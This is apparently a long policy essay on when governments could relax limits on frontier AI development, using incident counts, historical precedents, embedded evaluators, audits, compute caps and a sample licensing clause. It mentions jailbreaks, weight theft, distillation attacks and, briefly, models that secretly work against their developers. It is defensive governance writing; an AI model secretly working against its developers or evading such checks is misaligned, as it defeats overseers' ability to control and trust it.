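To measure the effect of controls on the world, an official would have to track a type of harm across all models, including downloaded ones. Firms that investigate break-ins are better placed to do this than AI companies because they start with the victim. They could record which models the attackers used when the evidence allows, and separately report the cases where they can't tell.

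### The reward for not looking

Measuring the effect of controls is harder if companies are rewarded for low incident counts. A company with 33 real incidents and a detection rate of 60 percent records about 20. If it dismisses half of its investigators and the detection rate drops to 30 percent, it will record about 10. It has saved money and halved its recorded incidents without reducing misuse, while a competitor that spent heavily on finding misuse would probably report more than before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, identifies this bias in the disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic, since companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

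If officials promised to relax a limit on AI development once recorded incidents fell below 15, a careless company that recorded few incidents would pass, while a careful company that recorded more would fail. A company could also choose whichever way of counting incidents gave the lowest total. Staff might stop reporting near misses if each report delayed the next model. A government that wanted to relax a limit might also be tempted to underfund the office that collects reports.

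People who want to keep the limit would have an incentive to overstate misuse. Campaigners or commercial rivals could submit every trivial case they found, so an official can't assume that all the errors will make misuse look rarer than it is.

Planted accounts offer some protection against a company reporting fewer incidents because it has stopped looking, since it will also stop catching the testers. A company that catches 80 of 100 planted cases and reports 27 real incidents has given better evidence than one that catches 20 of 100 and reports seven, even though the estimated total is about 34 or 35 real incidents in both cases.

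## What happened when other technologies' restrictions were tied to safety conditions?

An official who distrusts incident counts can tie a limit to other conditions, such as a list of completed steps or an expert review. Governments and scientists have tried both with other dangerous technologies, and in one case they dropped a restriction without meeting any condition.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species. They often grew this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared creating a new disease by accident. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. The delay was to last until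 scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them.

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists universally observed the recombinant DNA moratorium. That is probably true of open research, but nobody inspected laboratories, and the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

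In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Berg and Singer, who helped organise the meeting, admit that there was little data to base the decision on. The scientists could not show that the experiments were harmless, so they relied on containment. They voted to resume most of the work under strict rules, with only a handful against. One opponent was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now thought such rules unnecessary.

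The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains how they worked. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and protective clothing (P4), and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the highest, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

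NIH then loosened the rules in stages, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, set out for Congress:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | New guidelines, with a procedure for revising them |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more experiments, and less reporting to NIH |
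| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Further revision, but the rules stay compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

For each change, NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before an advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director then made the decision. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory.

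Some evidence supported the loosening. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* after experiments with it had produced no harmful effects. Specialists had concluded in 1977 that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. But commercial pressure for fewer rules was also growing from a new industry, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that companies could patent genetically engineered organisms.

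NIH was not an independent regulator, because it also funded recombinant DNA research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that one agency should not do both. NIH later added members of the public to its advisory committee. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a citizens' board spent months writing its own guidelines after a public hearing in 1976, according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

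The scientists who thought the danger was small turned out to be right. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. By the rule of three, even one million would put the chance of such harm below about 3 in a million per experiment. But most of this evidence came after NIH had loosened the rules, so although the decision turned out well, the evidence doesn't show that NIH knew enough when it made it.

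NIH could also relax the rules for a strain that laboratories had already studied for years, but officials can't do that for AI models that don't exist yet. The biologists were mainly worried about accidents, whereas misuse controls have to stop people who change their methods when a safeguard blocks them, so even a million harmless conversations with a model are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

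### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced a halt to new federal funding for some of this work, after a series of safety failures at government laboratories. The U.S. Government (2014) limited the pause to research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and wanted to use the time to assess the risks and benefits.

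In January 2017 the White House science office told agencies that they could end the pause on funding gain-of-function research once they adopted a suitable process for reviewing proposals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted one that December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause. Anyone could check that HHS had adopted a process, but HHS didn't have to show that it worked before the pause ended.

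The HHS review of risky pathogen research was not very strong. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that its recommendations were not binding and that it had handled only three proposals by January 2023. According to HHS, two of those were old projects that the pause had interrupted. Three proposals in five years could mean that scientists proposed little dangerous research, or that agencies failed to refer it. The GAO, Congress's auditor, could not rule out the second explanation. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve a dangerous enough pathogen. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes the auditors as saying this wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations".

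A replacement policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), said the previous administration had allowed dangerous research with too little oversight, and it suspended federal funding for work that might be dangerous. Officials took 441 days to finish the new policy, and the suspension stayed in force until then.

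The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund borderline work if a review body finds that it falls outside the ban. The suspension ends only when the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027. This is another precondition that officials can meet by setting up a procedure.

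The policy describes the review body as an "independent third-party", but the agencies that fund the research will set it up, and it will only make recommendations to them. Scientists first decide whether their own work is covered. The review body may audit up to 25 percent of the cases in which scientists say their work isn't covered, with no minimum, so a false statement has at most a one in four chance of being audited in any year.

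Critics object that the ban on gain-of-function research is itself dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that broad definitions will stop research needed to fight future outbreaks. AI developers could raise a similar objection to limits on their work, since defenders also need capable models.

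The government could restore these limits quickly because it was paying for the research. It has much less control over privately funded work, which the new policy doesn't cover, and most AI companies' funding is private. Restoring a limit also can't erase what scientists have already published. Papers from 2012 explaining how researchers made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets remained available during both suspensions.

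### Iran's nuclear programme

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The relief could begin only after Iran had taken a list of steps and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, had confirmed them.

Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It also had to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms by shipping out or diluting the rest, and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete so it could not produce plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors could check nearly all of these steps by counting or weighing.

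The negotiators had chosen the numbers based on how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the steps would lengthen this from two or three months to about a year, which was supposed to give other countries time to notice a breach and respond. An AI precondition could use a similar measure, such as how long an attacker with stolen methods and smuggled chips would need to build a dangerous model, though nobody can yet estimate that nearly as well.

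On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the steps, and sanctions relief began the same day. Inspectors stayed, and over the next two years they found Iran within its main limits, except that it twice held slightly too much heavy water, which is used in some reactors, and corrected the excess both times.

The agreement also had an unusual way of restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance and the dispute remained unresolved, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would restore them, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

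The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had not found Iran in breach. President Trump objected that some limits would expire after 10 or 15 years and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Israel had just published captured records of Iran's earlier weapons research, which critics took as proof that Iran could not be trusted. Verifying Iran's compliance could not settle whether the terms were good enough.

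Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began exceeding them in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed 3.67 percent and close to weapons grade, and it had reduced inspectors' access. Talks to revive the deal failed. In June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of the 60 percent material, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. That month, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

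Snapback had a mixed record as well. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, seven weeks before the right to do so was due to expire, and UN sanctions returned in September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. The sanctions came back on paper almost automatically, but Iran still had the uranium and the experience it had gained with better centrifuges.

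For AI, the 2018 withdrawal matters more than the bombing. A developer has less reason to spend heavily on meeting a precondition without some assurance that a new government won't restore the limit for unrelated reasons.

The comparison with Iran also has limits. The countries offering Iran relief already had nuclear weapons or powerful allies, and they were restraining another country. With AI, the United States and China would have to restrain their own leading companies, and each would be asking the other to accept inspectors. AI safeguards are also harder to inspect than centrifuge halls. Inspectors can work out how much uranium a plant could enrich by counting its centrifuges, but they can't learn how many attackers get past an AI system's filters that way.

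### Encryption exports

During the Cold War the United States treated encryption as a weapon, and exporters needed the government's permission to sell it abroad, because officials wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. In the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys were at most 40 bits long. That allows about 1.1 trillion keys, few enough for a computer to try them all.

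The US government proposed conditions for relaxing its rules on encryption exports. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper chip, a device with strong encryption and a spare key that officials could use with legal authority. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and the plan failed. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a similar system of spare keys. In 1998 the government dropped that requirement, before companies had built such a system on a large scale. In January 2000 it removed most of the remaining restrictions on ordinary commercial products.

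American restrictions on exporting strong encryption became hard to defend because foreigners already had it, not because anyone had shown it was safe to export. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had been spreading over the internet since 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The restrictions cost American companies sales and did little to keep encryption from people abroad.

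The permitted encryption also became easier to break as computers improved. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. A machine that fast could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

Court rulings added to the pressure to loosen the rules on encryption. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. In April 2000 a different appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, though it left open how far the government could still restrict it.

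Strong encryption went on to protect online shopping, banking and private messages. Police still complain that it hides criminals' communications, but no catastrophe followed that would have justified keeping the controls. The old limits also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption designed for export, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

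Encryption software is a good comparison for a finished AI model because people can copy both. It is a poor comparison for training a new model, because writing a program like PGP required only a home computer. Encryption also mainly protects its users, whereas a model that can find security flaws helps attackers as readily as defenders. Loosening encryption controls turned out well, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that loosening AI controls would too.

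### Which differences matter for AI

| Case | Condition for relaxing the restriction | Judge | Restored later? | How easily others could copy the restricted thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Containment, then growing evidence of safety | Scientists, then NIH | No general return to the 1976 rules | Easily, with a laboratory |
| Gain-of-function, 2017 | A review process | The departments that funded the research | Yes, in 2025 | Published methods easily, the work only with a laboratory |
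| Iran | Listed physical steps | IAEA inspectors | Yes, by the United States in 2018 and the UN in 2025 | Slowly, with large plants and scarce materials |
| Encryption | None that anyone met | The US government | No | Almost free, over the internet |

An observable condition is useful only if meeting it reduces the danger. Checking that HHS had a review process was easier than counting Iran's centrifuges, but the count was much more informative about the risk. Policymakers designing chip controls could borrow quite a lot from the Iran deal's inspections and numerical limits. Controls on misuse are more like the containment rules for recombinant DNA, where the best evidence came from testing a specific safeguard, for example by checking whether a strain could survive outside the laboratory.

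The recombinant DNA case is the best argument against insisting on an independent judge, because NIH had a conflict of interest and still made decisions that turned out well. But NIH was also lucky that the danger was small. If the danger had been serious, scientists and industry would have pushed about as hard to loosen the rules. Outsiders could also object at the committee's public meetings, but they can't when an AI company decides privately that its own safeguards are good enough. Independence was not sufficient either, since the US government ignored the findings of the most independent judge of the four.

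The power to restore a restriction is most useful before the restricted technology or knowledge has spread. In 2025 the UN could restore sanctions and the White House could suspend research grants, but neither could remove knowledge gained in the meantime. If American officials had tightened the encryption rules again in 2001, they would have achieved almost nothing, because the programs were already widespread.

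Training a frontier AI model requires large, scarce equipment that governments can find, as uranium enrichment did in Iran. But once the model's weights have spread, they are as hard to control as PGP encryption software. An official who wants to be able to reverse a decision to relax limits should therefore demand, before training begins, evidence that the safety conditions have been met.

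## How could a precondition be written, checked and reversed?

Lawmakers who set such a precondition must first decide whose controls have to be good enough. A rule that applies to each company separately lets one with strong safeguards go ahead while its rivals wait. This works for misuse, because each company controls access to its own models, but it works less well for proliferation, because a thief can choose the company with the weakest security. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the second-best set of weights is nearly as valuable to a thief as the best.

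If limits instead stayed in place until every company met the precondition, the most careless one would hold up the others. A company that had fallen behind might prefer to fail, since that would stop the leaders from getting further ahead. A mixture is probably best, with each company proving its own safeguards and weight security, and governments showing that chip controls and other shared protections work.

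A company can also set terms for itself. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops trying to make its models more capable, defines the pause to fit its own teams, and starts again if nobody follows. This is nearly the opposite of a safety precondition, because training resumes when rivals keep going, even if the safeguards aren't ready.

The next choice is whether to set a pass mark or weigh all the evidence. With a pass mark, companies know what they have to achieve, but assessors can still disagree about whether a company has achieved it. METR had access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.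 Anthropic could therefore have continued under a rule based on overall risk, but might have had to stop under one based on the threshold.

Weighing evidence lets assessors use more of what they know, but a high standard of proof is hard to reach. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* gives the example of models that secretly work against their developers. To bring that risk down to 0.25 percent, a developer would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the risk before that evidence would be about 3 percent. A developer could therefore have good reason to think a model is safe and still be far from proving it to that standard. A sensible rule might set a few tests that every company must pass and let a judge weigh the rest of the evidence.

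Relaxing a limit in small steps gives problems a chance to appear before the next step. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) similarly describes pacing as going faster when security and resilience are good and slowing down when they aren't. But if steps come every month and incident reports take half a year to arrive, several more steps could be taken before problems from the first are reported. Five increases of 20 percent also multiply a limit by about 2.5, so each application for an increase should be judged against the original limit as well as the latest one.

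### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders therefore examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats.

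Evaluators with this much access could catch failures that customers never see. They could find out whether filters run on contractors' platforms, whether one person acting alone can copy the weights, and how quickly staff respond to a suspicious account. They can't see what people do with downloaded or distilled models or how well a rival guards its weights, and they can't detect an intruder who left no trace in Anthropic's logs. METR's first published work under the arrangement dealt with automated AI research, not with misuse or theft.

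METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a fair concern about proliferation, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment. An official deciding whether a precondition had been met would need the unredacted version.

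Thieves can also get into a frontier company through its evaluators. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anyone with employee-like access to a frontier company needs security as good as the company's own.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and its staff are too close socially to people at AI companies. Gyges says some METR staff would have to withdraw from the work under the standards that apply to accountants. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

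Evaluators' lack of authority seems the most serious problem. METR could hire more people, since it recently raised about $71 million in commitments. But Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and a bank can't remove those supervisors. His proposed legislation would fix much of this by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators.

### The Accord's auditors and government tests

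Six companies have promised something weaker in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that their leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that companies are to have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure staff fix the problems. The controls must address cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking systems on their own. Mascellino's summary doesn't mention stolen weights or distillation.

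The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

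The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own standards even if those standards are weak, so a precondition that required only a clean audit would let the company help set the standard it has to meet.

The government also tests models before release. An executive order of 2 June calls for work with companies to strengthen computer systems and protect American technology from theft (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that under the resulting framework, which the White House reviewed with four companies in August, developers may submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release. Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*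 describes a similar agreement with three companies, under which CAISI leads the tests.

Government testers may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private evaluators don't. But 30 days is shorter than the eight-week laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran. The 30 days also start after the company has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months, so a thief could already have the weights.

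| Check | What it can reveal about misuse | What it can reveal about proliferation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Gaps in filters, logs and responses | Who can reach the weights and training methods | Rivals, copies outside the company, undetected intruders |
| Accord auditors | Whether controls on the listed risks work | Little, unless the company adds theft to their task | Weaknesses in the standards themselves |
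| Minimum internal standards | What the company has promised to do | Whatever the company includes | Whether staff keep the promise |
| Government testing | What a model can do shortly before release | How valuable the weights would be to a thief | Theft before the test, attacks after release |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would fill some gaps in proliferation controls. Developers would give a government agency details of their security on request and have a way to report distillation attacks to it. The government could also block dangerous deployments, with safeguards to stop officials from abusing that power. Even under these rules, no one would check the developers of open-weight models abroad.

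### Safety cases or computing caps?

Those who want to slow AI down disagree about whether the limit should depend on a judgment of safety. Amodei's plan relies on such a judgment because it would let the government block models that lack matching safety and security. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring a cap on the computing that companies use for AI research. Under the approach Westover criticises, a company can deploy a model only after convincing outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape control. If the auditors aren't convinced, development stops until the company has dealt with their concerns.

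Westover objects that this overlooks theft, since a rival or criminal could steal new training methods from a company that had never built a dangerous model. Westover points to press reports from October that researchers from Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, had got inside Anthropic. Waiting for a dangerous model may also mean acting too late. Other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

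The rule could also make it harder to know how dangerous models are. A company that expected trouble from its auditors would have a reason to keep a model private and avoid tests in which the model might misbehave.

Westover's other main argument is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with official endorsement. The lack of clear standards would also let auditors favour some companies over others. Westover adds that auditors could instead be too strict and stop development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

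Some of this doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal, which covers training and internal use as well as release, and includes security. The argument about proof is also weaker for misuse and theft than for loss of control, because a government can hire skilled people to attack a company's filters or try to steal dummy weights, but it can't test the company's alignment methods on a hostile superintelligence. The people it hires may still miss something, so Westover is right that a safety case shouldn't be the only protection.

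Westover would start with a cap, a waiting period or both. The cap could limit spending on computing for AI research to zero, or to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026. The waiting period could keep models out of AI research for six months after their development. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk, and governments would try to negotiate an international ban.

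Larsen and Dean (2026) explain in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how an auditor could check a cap. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it ran and, where relevant, which model and data it used. It would then classify each job by whether it helped make models more capable, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, while the share used by programs that monitor for misuse rises from 4 to 11 percent.

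Counting chip-hours is much easier than judging a safety case, but Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research and that many cases are borderline.

The source of computing for safety research is also debatable. The AI Futures Project would take it from capabilities research and protect customers' share. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which companies can take it from customers instead. Doing so early reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous version of the model. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured, but they are a reason not to guarantee customers a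 fixed share.

### What a waiting period would delay

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. A government agency could extend this period substantially. Lifland likes the idea and has estimated the effect of this and other delays. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a computing cap.

| Measure | What it puts off | Estimated delay |
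|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

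Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges produced by the group's own model of AI progress. The estimate for the 60 to 90 day period assumes that the period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small updates. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

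A waiting period does more than the pretraining delay because it slows the research itself, but it needs the same computing records as a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that without those records a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

None of these measures requires better controls on misuse or theft. A company with no filters at all could obey a 15 percent cap. But a cap can serve as the limit in a precondition, which the company may exceed only after showing that its controls work.

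### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration that combines the two methods. Its numbers are placeholders.

1. Limit. In any quarter, a licensed developer may use for capabilities research no more than 15 percent of the computing it had in the last quarter of 2026. The Licensing Office may raise a developer's cap by 5 percentage points at a time.
2. Evidence on misuse. Before each increase, testers whom the Office chooses and pays spend 60 days attacking the developer's best model through every route that customers, contractors and employees use. They must find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons or network attacks, and the developer must catch at least 80 of 100 planted accounts.
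3. Evidence on proliferation. Attackers with the best available AI models and an employee's login must fail to remove dummy weights. Other testers must fail to distil more capability than the Office has specified in advance. The Office must also estimate when someone outside the licensing scheme will have a comparable model, and find that defences will be ready by then.
4. Judge. The Office has no role in funding or promoting AI. It decides within 60 days, publishes its reasons, and refuses the increase if it is in doubt. The developer may appeal to a court.
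5. Expiry. Each increase ends after 180 days unless the Office renews it on new evidence. The developer may not use a new model, even internally, until it has passed the same tests.
6. Restoring the limit. The developer returns to 15 percent within 72 hours if someone steals its weights, if misuse of its model kills anyone or causes more than $10 million in damage, or if the Office finds that it hid an incident. If someone outside the scheme publishes the weights of a comparable model, the Office reviews every increase within 30 days.

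The clause bases the cap on computing in 2026 because a cap based on current computing would let a company double its research by doubling its data centres. Raising the cap from 15 to 20 percent allows a third more research, so the steps aren't tiny.

The expiry date means the limit comes back if officials do nothing, much as UN sanctions on Iran did under snapback. It also makes the clause a lot of work to administer. Tests and a decision can take 120 days, so a developer would have to start applying for renewal 60 days after getting an increase. Congress would need to give the Office enough staff, or limits would return because of a backlog.

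### A serious incident at the licensed company

Suppose a developer may use up to 20 percent of its computing for capabilities research when a criminal jailbreaks its model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, causing $30 million in damage. The developer must go back to 15 percent within 72 hours, which means stopping a quarter of that research. An auditor can confirm the cut from the computing records.

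But the model is still on sale, and whoever discovered the jailbreak could sell that too. The clause slows work on future models without protecting the next hospital. It therefore also needs a power to make the company restrict or withdraw the current model until testers confirm that the weakness is gone. The Office should also try the jailbreak on other companies' models, since a universal jailbreak may work on them too.

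The company might argue that the criminal would have succeeded without AI. Investigators are unlikely to settle that in three days, so the cap should return provisionally while they work. If they clear the company, it will have lost some weeks of research at the higher level, a fairly small loss compared with leaving a dangerous weakness in place.

A worse problem is that a company that reports the attack loses a quarter of its capabilities research, while one that hides it loses the same amount only if it is caught. The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger, perhaps a year without any increase. Embedded evaluators would help, provided the law let them report directly to the Office and stopped the company from removing them for doing so.

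If the incident were a theft of weights, returning to 15 percent would delay the creation of a more valuable set while the company repaired its security, but it would not recover the stolen weights.

### A comparable open-weight model abroad

Now suppose that a Chinese company publishes a model as capable as the licensed developer's best. The Office had expected this to take nine months, but it has taken four. The licensed developer has passed every test and done nothing wrong.

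Restoring the licensed developer's limit would not remove the published model from anyone's computer, but it might slow development of the next one. The AI Futures Project argues that when American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less capable models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The Office would therefore want to know how the Chinese company built its model. If it distilled the licensed developer's model, the distillation tests were too easy and the increase should end. If it worked independently, ending the increase would do much less good. The Office may never find out how the model was built.

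The tests in the clause stay the same whatever anyone else has published, so the licensed developer can't use a downloadable foreign model as an excuse for weaker safeguards. If that model is as good as the developer's current one, safeguards on the current one may no longer matter, but they would still matter for the better model that the next increase would help the developer build.

The Office should also correct its forecast. If defenders need six months to prepare and comparable models now appear after four months, the Office would have to refuse the next increase just when the developer had its strongest argument that it was losing the race. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States can wait, because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. That advantage depends partly on the chip controls that smugglers have been evading.

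The clause makes no exception for a foreign rival about to take the lead. Legislators could add one, but then, as under Plan B, a failure to control proliferation would be enough to lift the limit. They would do better to decide this when writing the law than to leave it to officials with 30 days to respond.

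## Why make misuse and proliferation controls a precondition?

Making these controls a precondition would slow down companies that have done nothing wrong, so it needs a good justification. Supporters can offer six arguments, some much stronger than others. Two of them, that proliferation is permanent and that defenders need time, on their own justify only a delay, which a simple waiting period might provide just as well.

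### More capable models, more dangerous attackers

If safeguards stay the same as models become more capable, the same share of attackers gets through, but each can do more harm. Expected harm therefore rises with each new model unless the safeguards improve, so they should improve first. Lehane takes this position for OpenAI, writing that safeguards must "continue to stay ahead of capabilities".

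Safeguards may have to be far ahead of model capabilities. In the earlier illustration, 2.6 percent of would-be attackers got past the safeguards. If the next model raises each attacker's chance of success by 90 percentage points instead of 1, keeping the number of successful attacks the same would require safeguards that let through only about 0.03 percent, or one attacker in 3,500.

A developer can't be sure in advance how much more capable a new model will be. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level of hacking ability. But Brockman concedes in *The Defender's Window* that the break-in showed the company had underestimated its models. A company that underestimates its model will also overestimate how far its safeguards are ahead of the model's abilities, which is a reason to make it prove the safeguards are adequate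 before it continues development.

The claim that more capable models make attackers more dangerous is less certain in biology than in hacking. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices without it. If larger trials of newer models with their safeguards off kept finding no effect, the argument would apply to far fewer kinds of attack. AISI's tests leave little doubt about models' hacking capability, so the argument would be weakened there only if actual damage fell as models improved, which would suggest that they help defenders more than attackers.

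### Spread is permanent

Model weights can't be recalled once others have copied them, while a government can end a delay at any time, so it should wait if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely and the drawbacks are acceptable. Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "off switch", the ability to halt AI development on demand, and say it would help against terrorism even if fears about misaligned AI are mistaken. They expect developers to release highly capable models openly unless controls are strengthened.

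Some illustrative numbers show when waiting pays. Suppose that relaxing a limit now carries a 4 percent chance that someone will use a copied model to cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and that each year of waiting costs $100 billion in lost benefits. Waiting is worthwhile if

cost of waiting < fall in the chance of catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe.

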